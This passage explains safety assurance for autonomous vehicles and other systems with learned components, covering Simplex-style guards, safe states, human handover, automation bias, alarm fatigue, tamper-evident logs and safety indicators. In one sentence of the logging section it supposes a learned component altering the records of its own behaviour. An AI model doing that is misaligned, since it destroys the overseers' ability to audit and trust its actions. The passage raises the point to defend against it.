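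Some shared "errors" are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly and found that in some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement by limiting the ways to be wrong, but they let models guess correctly too. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

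Most of these results concern language models, and none of the rates carries over directly to a pedestrian detector. Perception systems have their own common causes of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe artificially altered images that disrupt any classifier, and fog or low sun can degrade several cameras at once.

### Guards without learning

A conventional guard, such as radar with emergency braking, avoids the mistakes that learned systems share, and engineers can verify it by established methods. Its supporters also argue that it needs to recognise only that a collision is imminent, because in the last second the only useful responses are to brake or steer away, whatever the cause. The results of Volvo's simulation fit this view. US regulators evidently see value in such systems too, since they will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September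 2029.

Critics reply that such a guard covers too few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions are only some of these. Some harms involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a guard that only brakes would not prevent them.

A simple guard also causes false alarms, because it cannot distinguish a harmless object from a dangerous one. Uber's one-second delay was meant to suppress false alarms, but the car travelled 19 m during it. The main system may also have to choose a worse manoeuvre when the best one is safe but passes close enough to an obstacle to trigger the brakes.

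Only a simple guard can support a strong safety claim, but many hazards have no such guard. Designers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of a shared road, which removes the need for sophisticated perception. Where a car has to share the road, a guard that uses some learned information might brake less often than a simple one, provided that information doesn't reintroduce a common cause of failure.

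### When a guard may use learned outputs

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, work out when that is possible. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which applies the Simplex idea of a verified fallback to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, and a safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer stops the car.

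The algorithm comes with a guarantee. It detects every obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The safety layer is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 m high from 30 m away. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop within 30 m from 58 km/h. For an obstacle 0.3 m high, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 10 m and the safe speed to 30 km/h. The size of the smallest obstacle that matters therefore sets the speed limit.

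Perception Simplex brakes too often because it cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane boundaries from the learned system. Its safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores any further away.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee under one condition. The learned function that supplies the information must be independent of the one that the safety layer guards, meaning that neither feeds the other, directly or through other functions. Lane detection and obstacle detection satisfy this if they work side by side. The theorem then states that

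P(unsafe action | lanes right, obstacle missed by the learned system) = 0

Under a second theorem, the safety layer must not use information from any function that feeds the guarded one. If the learned obstacle detector and the safety layer both use images prepared by the same program, a single fault in that program can cause errors in both. The scheme also excludes functions that depend on the guarded one, such as the learned route planner, because using their output would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

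Independence here means that neither learned function feeds the other, but their failures can still be statistically dependent. The same glare can spoil lane and obstacle detection at once, and the guarantee does not cover this case. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.1, an unguarded missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.2. If both learned functions fail, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a probability of an unsafe action of 0.55 without a safety layer, 0.10 with Perception Simplex and 0.19 with Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex protects less against double failures than Perception Simplex but causes fewer unnecessary stops.

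Tests in a driving simulator measured the benefit, with ten runs for each design and scenario. The learned system missed an obstacle in every run. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time, and both guarded designs always stopped. When the obstacle stood near the lane but not in it, no car hit it, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs. Synergistic Simplex completed it in seven, and those runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded car.

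In a separate experiment, the safety layer, before braking, sent the learned planner the position of the missed obstacle and let it propose a new route. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner found an acceptable route in time. This exchange is easier to justify because the safety layer checks the new route and brakes if that route fails.

These are small tests, run on clear days with no other traffic. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection as well. They rightly say that a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, and argue that the assumption therefore adds no new requirement. But Perception Simplex would still stop for an obstacle in that car's path, while Synergistic Simplex might dismiss it as being in another lane.

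They also assume that no sensor fails. The learned system in the simulator uses lidar and cameras, and the safety layer uses only lidar, so a lidar fault could cause both to fail at once. A designer who adopts the scheme would need another way to detect such a fault and a response that doesn't depend on lidar.

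## Failing safely and handing over to people

Detecting a failure, such as the loss of a car's lidar, helps only if the system has a safe way to respond. It can stop, continue with reduced function, or hand over to a person, and the right choice depends on where the system is and what it is doing.

### Stopping, slowing down or handing over

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that halts, and then the railway takes it out of service. Halting works because signals keep other trains away. An airliner in flight has to keep flying on its remaining equipment until it reaches a runway. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the plant is safe only while the fuel is cooled. If a faulty infusion pump is giving dopamine to a baby whose blood pressure depends on it, stopping the pump may do more harm than the fault.

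The safe state can also change from one minute to the next. An airplane can stop where it is if its learned guidance fails during taxiing, but not after take-off. A stopped car is normally safe at the kerb but can block an ambulance if it is in the road. This happened in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, when a Waymo driverless taxi froze across a street near a mass shooting. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the ambulance driver had to reverse out and take another route.

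Reduced function suits cases where the system's output is uncertain but it can still operate. The National Academies committee describes a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, because it may be able to identify the object from closer up.

A backup that only has to bring the system to a safe state can be much less reliable than the main system, because it runs only briefly. Suppose a car's main driving system fails once in 1,000 hours, and a backup with the same failure rate needs ten seconds to bring the car to the roadside. If the failures are independent, the backup fails during those ten seconds with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10/3,600, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The car would then lose both systems about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

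But the backup may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the car tests it only once every ten hours, a broken backup goes undetected for five hours on average, so the probability that it is broken at any given moment is 0.005. The car then loses both systems about 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, well over 1,000 times as often. Testing the backup every minute cuts this contribution to about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

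### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

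Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact. It would make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact with a person, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The software located the impact from its latest tracking data, but the woman was lying on the road and the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The data placed her beside the car, so the software chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software determined that it still had to move. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

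*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) adds that the car asked Cruise's remote assistance centre for guidance but moved without waiting for a reply. A video clip of the crash reached the centre within seconds, too late for anyone there to prevent the dragging. The car's perception system failed to recognise the movement as dangerous, although a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

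Exponent doubts that the car could have avoided hitting her. Koopman thinks it might have if it had slowed down while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, before the Nissan hit her. Neither disputes the cause of the second movement. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the car dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make it safer by reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state.

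Pulling over has its own hazards, and Cruise's version relied on the tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. After a collision, a system should therefore move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is under or against the car, and the lack of a tracked pedestrian does not count as such evidence. The software should also record the collision and treat a person as possibly under the car until someone has checked. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

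By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost at once, according to the NTSB. A remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, and the child reported minor injuries. In a letter to Senator Markey (2026), however, Waymo says its cars should pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from an agent. This rule is safe only if the software can first rule out a trapped person, which Cruise's software could not do.

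### When a thousand cars ask at once

Stopping and waiting for a person to respond can also be unsafe. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

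Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions on the day of the power outage. But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited in the road. Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

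Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If 1,000 cars ask a question at once and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, the 70 agents can answer 140 questions a minute. The last car then waits about seven minutes, and it may ask again at the next dark junction. The same agents would have little trouble on a normal day, because the cars ask at different times. The company could therefore have counted such requests for years without learning how many would arrive together.

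The power cut was therefore a different kind of common cause, because it made all the cars need the same scarce safeguard at once without breaking any of them. A designer can use the number of people available to work out how many cars can depend on them at once. If no car should wait in traffic for more than a minute, at most 140 cars may depend on an answer at the same moment, and any others in the area need a way to reach a parking place without an answer.

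Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue by letting the learned system act with less confirmation, so Waymo needs evidence that the confirmations were rarely necessary. The 7,000 crossings provide some evidence, but agents had approved some of them, and even if all of them were safe, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that the error rate is below about one in 2,300.

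Waymo also paused its service during the outage, told the cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This treated the fleet as one system with its own safe state. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some stalled cars were blocking others, so clearing a junction could require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the agents deal with each car separately.

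A similar event in China shows that an unplanned stop can be a poor safe state. On 31 March 2026, over 100 Baidu driverless taxis froze in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026).

In both cities, people who had not agreed to deal with the cars' problems had to do so. San Francisco's emergency director said police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance", and one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* now requires companies to respond to emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds.

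People on the scene also have to be able to direct the car. During a power cut in San Francisco, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, links the recall to manually controlled junctions, which a power cut produces.

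### When a safeguard goes silent

A safeguard can fail by giving no answer, because the network drops, the power fails or the monitor crashes. Designers should decide in advance how the system will respond when this happens, and in nearly every case it should reduce the learned component's authority.

If a system treated no response from a check as approval, anything that stopped the check would also remove the protection. Checks are also more likely to stop responding when conditions are bad. An overload that delays a monitor may also delay the learned component, and a storm that cuts the network may also degrade the camera images. An attacker may be able to jam a check even if they cannot make it approve a bad output.

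| What goes silent | Response | What the response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote adviser | Follow cautious on-board rules to a parking place | A time limit on waiting |
| Network | The same | All the necessary software and maps in the vehicle |
| Main power | Slow down and leave the road | A separate battery, tested often |
| Monitor | The fallback takes over | A switch that selects the fallback unless told otherwise |
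| Person approving an agent's payment | The payment lapses | A record, so that the agent cannot assume consent |

Engineers can detect a dead monitor by having it send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to the switch. Suppose the signal arrives ten times a second and the switch calls the fallback after three missing signals. Detection then takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m, so the trigger distance has to increase by 6 m. If the connection loses 1% of signals at random, three losses in a row will cause a false takeover about once every 28 hours. Acting after two would shorten the trigger distance by 2 m but cause a false takeover about every 17 minutes. Real losses often come in bursts, so engineers have to measure them instead of relying on this calculation.

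The classic protection against loss of power is a device that needs power to stay out of the safe state. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop if the current fails. Heavy trucks use air pressure to hold off spring-loaded parking brakes. This works where the same state is safe in every situation. On a fast road, brakes that clamp shut when the power fails would create a new hazard, so a car needs stored energy for a controlled stop. If steering, braking and a simple computer together draw 3 kW for 30 seconds, they use 25 watt-hours, less than many laptop batteries hold.

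If the network fails, a vehicle cannot reach its remote helpers, so the safe response has to run on board. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if an agent does not respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told him that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), its report on seven companies, that this assumes the car can reach such a place without guidance.

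The objection is partly right. During the San Francisco outage, the delay came from the queue of requests, so a rule that responds only to a broken connection would not have helped. The time limit has to cover slow answers as well as missing ones, and it has to run out before traffic boxes the car in.

Each reduction in a system's authority must leave it in a safe state. A rule of stopping whenever in doubt would have kept Cruise's car from moving, but the same rule left cars standing in front of fire engines. A better rule bases the response on the information the system has. After a collision with a person, the car should stay still. At a dark junction with no one in the way, it should drive through slowly and carefully, or turn off and park.

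### How long a handover takes

A person can serve as the fallback only if the system stays safe until that person is in control. In the crash analysis, Exponent assumed that someone who is already driving needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected one, before the brakes begin to slow the car.

People supervising a machine may need several seconds to take over from it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control after a non-urgent prompt. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took around 25 seconds. People usually react faster to urgent prompts, so these times probably overestimate how long drivers would take in an emergency. But the study measured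 only when drivers took the controls, and working out what is happening on the road may take longer.

With these takeover times, some earlier calculations no longer hold. The limit of 0.5 m/s² on sideways acceleration kept a car in its lane for the 1.5 seconds that an attentive driver needs, but it lets the car drift 9 m in 6 seconds. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs 6 seconds covers 180 m before taking over, and one who needs 25 seconds covers 750 m. A designer who relies on the driver therefore has to plan for slow drivers rather than the median one, and give the car its own fallback for hazards that develop faster than slow drivers can respond. Uber's distracted operator in Tempe is a reminder that some people will not respond at all.

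Remote staff are even less suited to emergencies. Markey's office found average one-way signal delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds between car and agent, and the agent still has to understand the scene. Waymo says its agents take seconds to answer and play no part in avoiding collisions. All seven companies refused to disclose how often agents step in, so outsiders cannot judge whether the staffing is adequate.

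Of the seven, only Tesla lets remote staff drive its taxis, at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels 1.3 m during a 0.3-second delay, which is tolerable for moving a stranded car around an obstacle. At 30 mph it would travel 4 m before the operator's screen showed any change.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

People also review outputs, approving or rejecting each one before the system uses it. Their main weakness as reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

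In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
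| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Their error rate was 18% when the suggestion was right, and an assurance case that used this figure as the chance of missing a machine's mistake would understate that chance by a factor of three.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether training prevents automation bias. The 44 participants were general physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Graders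 who did not know which group each doctor was in gave the doctors offered flawed advice an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points.

The trial is small, and its written cases leave out the patient, who might have contradicted the AI. It also has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may come from losing good help. Errors were far more common than they would be in a useful product, which could have biased the result in either direction, since doctors who meet an error in every second case have more reason to become suspicious than doctors who meet one a month.

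A machine can also follow a person's wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses.

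All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. In this case, the car had been right, and the review led it to a worse decision. An answer that makes the car more cautious can take effect at once, but the car should check one that makes it less cautious against other evidence, such as whether the cameras still show an extended stop arm. If the two conflict, the car should stay where it is and pass the question to a second person.

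### What a reviewer needs

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time. If a learned component drafts 400 orders during an eight-hour shift, one approver working without breaks has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the approver can check at most 160 orders and will approve the rest without a proper check. The designer can hire more approvers or send fewer orders for review, for instance by letting conventional rules handle the routine ones.

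The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the component. A doctor who reads only the software's summary of a scan can notice that it is odd, but not that it leaves out a tumour. One remedy is to have the doctor record a finding before seeing the software's. This requires a full reading each time, so a hospital may reserve it for cases where a mistake is most serious. Similarly, a remote agent assisting a car needs the live pictures and a wider view, not only the question the car sends.

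Third, the reviewer needs the power to refuse. "Reject" and "not sure" have to be as easy to choose as "approve", and each has to lead to a safe state. If rejecting an order means a long form and a complaint from a manager, most people will approve it. Laws that require human oversight do not solve this problem, since a person can be assigned to review decisions and still have no real choice.

Designers can test whether human review works as they would test an automatic checker, by inserting outputs known to be wrong. If a reviewer sees 1,000 cases a week and 20 of them are planted errors, the hospital can tell within a few weeks whether that person catches 90% or 50% of them. The planted cases also make errors frequent enough that reviewers keep looking for them. Planted orders need careful handling because any that reach the real system are a hazard.

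### Alarms that people switch off

Every safeguard described so far can interrupt someone, and most of the interruptions will be unnecessary. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million situations will produce 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is real, so a person who ignores them all will be right about 99% of the time.

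Hospitals are an extreme example. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that bedside monitors in five intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

People respond to a stream of false alarms by reacting late or not at all, raising the threshold, or turning the alarm off. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers, the general alarm was set to record problems without sounding. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night.

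Designers make the same trade before anyone uses the system, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over at once because the city had complained about blocked lanes, though the only reason given in the investigation is reaching a minimal risk condition. Waymo is now reducing the confirmations that stranded its cars. Each change addresses a real complaint, but weakens a safeguard against rare accidents in response to frequent, visible problems.

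A less sensitive alarm can be safer if operators keep it switched on more of the time. Suppose one monitor detects 99% of hazards while it is on, but its false alarms lead operators to keep it on only 60% of the time. It then protects against about 59% of hazards. A monitor that detects 90% and stays on 98% of the time protects against about 88%. The assurance case should use the percentage of hazards the monitor protects against in practice, which requires recording how often people override or disable it.

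The easiest way to reduce the annoyance is usually to make the first response milder. A car that eases off the accelerator for a doubtful object disturbs its passengers less than one that brakes hard, so it can respond to doubtful objects more often. An agent that asks for approval only of irreversible steps will get more attention for each request. When operators need to switch off a safeguard, for maintenance or because it has broken, the override should expire after a set time. Until the safeguard is back, the system should show everyone that it is off and give the learned component less authority.

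## Keeping records as evidence

Many figures in an assurance case, such as how often people switch off a safeguard, depend on the system's records. After an accident, records let investigators determine what each part of the system did. During normal operation, they can show that an assumption no longer holds, such as an assumed rate at which a detector misses people at night. Over the years, they either support the claim that the system is safe or give the operator reason to withdraw it.

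The NTSB could explain the Uber crash in Tempe because the car had recorded its classifications and predicted paths, some of them only a tenth of a second apart. A log of the brake commands alone would have shown that the car braked too late, but not why. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers may need to treat logging as a critical function, which means separating it from less important software and assuring it as rigorously as other critical functions.

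### What one record holds

Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) on a dry night, and the detector misses a person in dark clothes standing in the car's lane. The record for that moment might contain the following entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Images captured at 21:14:07.300, command sent at 21:14:07.380 |
| Configuration | Car 212, detector version 8.3, monitor version 2.1, map version 40 |
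| Input | Fingerprints of the camera image and lidar scan, and where the car stored both |
| Output | No pedestrian in the lane |
| Score | None; the best discarded box scored 0.31, below the cut-off of 0.5 |
| Check result | Failed, because lidar shows an object 24 m ahead |
| Action | Learned controller proposed holding 14 m/s; monitor tripped and fallback braked |
| Operating conditions | Night, dry road, inside the approved area |

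With the braking and response times used earlier, the monitor's trigger distance at 14 m/s is 24.7 m, so it was right to trip at 24 m. The car needed 23.3 m to stop and came to rest about 0.7 m from the person. The score field shows that the detector had found something there but discarded it, so the cut-off or the training data is a likelier cause than a blocked camera. A record of only the final output would not have included this evidence.

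A fingerprint is a short number that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its fingerprint, so an investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that a stored image is the one the detector used. Nobody can recover the image from the fingerprint, so rerunning the decision also requires the image.

A software agent's record needs the same fields, but the input includes the full prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and the reply from every tool. If a person answered a question, the record should also include what that person could see. In the Austin school bus case, where a remote agent wrongly answered "No", this would help establish whether the agent misread a clear picture or had a poor one.

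### Making the record trustworthy

After an accident, an operator may be tempted to change the log, and an intruder or a software fault could also change it. Engineers can make such changes detectable by chaining the records together, so that each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the program that computes fingerprints. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint changes and so does every later one. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute them all. The car should therefore regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer. If it does so every minute, nobody can alter records more than about a minute old without being noticed. The software that writes the log should also run separately from the learned component, which could otherwise alter the records of its own behavior.

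The chain only reveals changes made after the car wrote a record. It preserves a false sensor reading as securely as a true one.

Investigators also need to put events in the right order. Cruise's taxi stopped and set off again within a tenth of a second, so logs from two clocks a tenth of a second apart could have reversed those events. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million is wrong by 4.3 seconds after a day. All parts should take their time from one clock, or regularly log how far their own clock differs from it. The record needs to show when each image was captured as well as when the command was given, because a car moving at 14 m/s that acts on an image 0.2 seconds old is already 2.8 m past where the image was taken.

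Storage limits how much the operator can keep. Eight cameras that each take ten 2 MB images a second produce 576 GB an hour, while ten 1 kB text records a second take only 36 MB. The operator can keep the text for years but has to select among the images. The car might hold the last minute of images, about 10 GB, and save them when the monitor intervenes, a person takes over or the car brakes hard. This captures only failures that lead to one of these events, so the car should also save a few random minutes for engineers to check for other failures.

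Images can also show faces, number plates and homes. Blurring the faces might change how the detector responds, so a rerun would not test the same thing. Engineers can instead encrypt each image with its own key, log every use of the key, and destroy it when the retention period ends. The fingerprint can stay in the chain. Short entries such as ten-digit patient numbers need extra care, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all ten billion possible numbers and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each number before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

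### Warnings before harm

A safety performance indicator is a measure with a threshold that tests whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a self-driving car keeps a gap of one metre between itself and pedestrians. This claim supports the more critical claim that the car will not hit them. An indicator could count violations of the one-metre gap, which would include a car stopping 0.7 m from a person without hurting them.

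Such violations are frequent enough to count. If the assurance case allows one per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 hours a month should have at most about 30 violations a month. Chance typically moves that number by five or six in either direction, so 45 would be a clear warning. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same fleet would have a fatal accident only about once every 28 years.

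A gap in metres doesn't account for speed, so engineers also use measures of time. *ViSTA* (2021), a framework for testing automated vehicles in simulation, includes time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit something if both kept their current velocities. This is defined only when the two are on a collision course, so it doesn't apply to a car travelling at 14 m/s that passes 0.7 m from a pedestrian on the kerb. *ViSTA* therefore also measures how long the car would take to cover the gap if it were heading straight for the person, here 0.05 seconds.

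Indicators can also track how often the monitor takes over and how often a checker rejects an output. If the assurance case assumes that the emergency brake acts once in 500 hours and the records show once in 200, the case contains an error, even if every car stopped in time.

A falling count is harder to interpret, because the detector may have improved or dirt on the radar may be keeping the monitor from reacting. Gap measurements can also miss dangerous events, since a car cannot record its distance from a person it never detected. Engineers can partly correct for this by measuring gaps afterwards from stored lidar scans. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs", which track whether the original indicators perform as expected.

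They also note that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators, but that why a given indicator contributes to safety often remains implicit. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) addresses this by linking indicators to the parts of the safety case they support. In its example, an aircraft taxiing autonomously can run off the side of the runway if it strays from the centreline. When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers can follow the links to the claims they need to re-examine.

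### A faulty car or a changed world

Bloomfield and Rushby note that operators can evaluate indicators for each car or for the whole fleet. Too many gap violations by one car suggest that its sensors are dirty or faulty, while too many across the fleet suggest a problem in the design or the safety case. Sorting the records by car, software version and place narrows the cause further.

| Where the excess occurs | Likely cause | How to check |
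|---|---|---|
| One car | Dirty or faulty sensor | Send another car along the same route |
| Cars with the latest software | The update | Return some of them to the old version |
| All cars in one district | A local change, such as roadworks | Examine the saved images from that district |
| All cars everywhere | The season, a shared map error or a wrong assumption | Compare with the same month last year and rerun stored scenes |

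In the example fleet, the average car has 0.3 violations a month. If violations were random and equally likely for every car, the chance that a particular car has six or more in a month would be below one in a million. Such a car almost certainly has a fault or an unusually hard route, such as one that passes a school every afternoon, so the check uses a second car on the same route to tell which.

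A faulty car can go to the workshop while the rest keep driving. A fleet-wide excess calls for a lower speed cap or a smaller operating domain until engineers find the cause. If they can't find or contain it, the operator has to withdraw the claim. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which airlines and manufacturers promptly report incidents and the FAA orders workarounds or repairs. The FAA sometimes grounds a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves safety in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

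### What still counts after a change

Service without failures can strengthen a claim about a system's reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for conventional systems in which engineers examine the design and start out 95% confident that it has no faults. Each hour without failure then supports about ten more, instead of one. Engineers could test for 10,000 hours, allow 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and use that year's record to justify the next. Early users face more risk than later ones, though still within tolerable limits. Like testing, the method relies on the future resembling the past, so a software update can undermine it. Engineers lack such initial confidence in a learned component, so the method is better suited to the conventional guards around it.

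Changing the model, the wording of the prompt or the camera creates a new configuration. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on evidence about software security, ties that evidence to one system version, configuration, specified property, set of assumptions and period. Anyone who compares two versions has to state how the claims about them correspond. For the systems in the earlier examples, the claims might correspond as follows.

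| Change | Evidence that still counts | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New detector model | Proofs about the monitor and fallback; braking tests | Error rates, calibration and the rate of takeovers |
| New prompt for an agent | Tests of limits enforced by code outside the model | Error rates and how often the agent asks for approval |
| New camera | Tests of the lidar and radar, if the camera doesn't interfere with them | Everything that depends on the images |
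| New city | Proofs whose assumptions hold there | Error rates, and checks of assumptions such as road grip |

Interference is a real possibility, as the clashing radars on Uber's Volvo showed.

Frequent updates limit what service records can show. If the example fleet gets a new model every month, no version accumulates more than 30,000 hours of service. By the 3/n rule, a month without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000 hours.

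Stored records allow a quicker but weaker test. Before releasing a new model, engineers can run it on the images from every past near miss to check whether it repeats known errors. The test won't reveal new errors in other scenes or show how a scene would have developed if the car had steered differently. The company can therefore install the model on a few cars first and compare their indicators with those of the rest.

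Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases of autonomous systems with learned components, including one for changes made while a system is in service. That template covers the adequacy of the agreed change, its correct implementation and deployment, and the infrastructure for making changes. Infrastructure matters especially when another company runs the component. If a supplier updates a hosted language model without notice, the operator is running a new configuration without knowing it. Logging the exact model version and rerunning a fixed set of test questions every day would help reveal the change.

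### Proofs, tests, estimates and open questions

The evidence in an assurance case varies in how much it establishes, so each item needs a label.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof under assumptions | The fallback stops the car in time if the brakes achieve 6 m/s² | The proof doesn't apply on a wet road where they achieve only 4 m/s² |
| Reproducible test | Detector version 8.3 finds no pedestrian in a particular stored image | The result covers that version and that image |
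| Statistical judgement | The fleet has at most one gap violation per 1,000 hours | The rate can change with the conditions |
| Unresolved question | Does the detector miss more people in dark clothes when it rains? | Nobody has enough data to answer yet |

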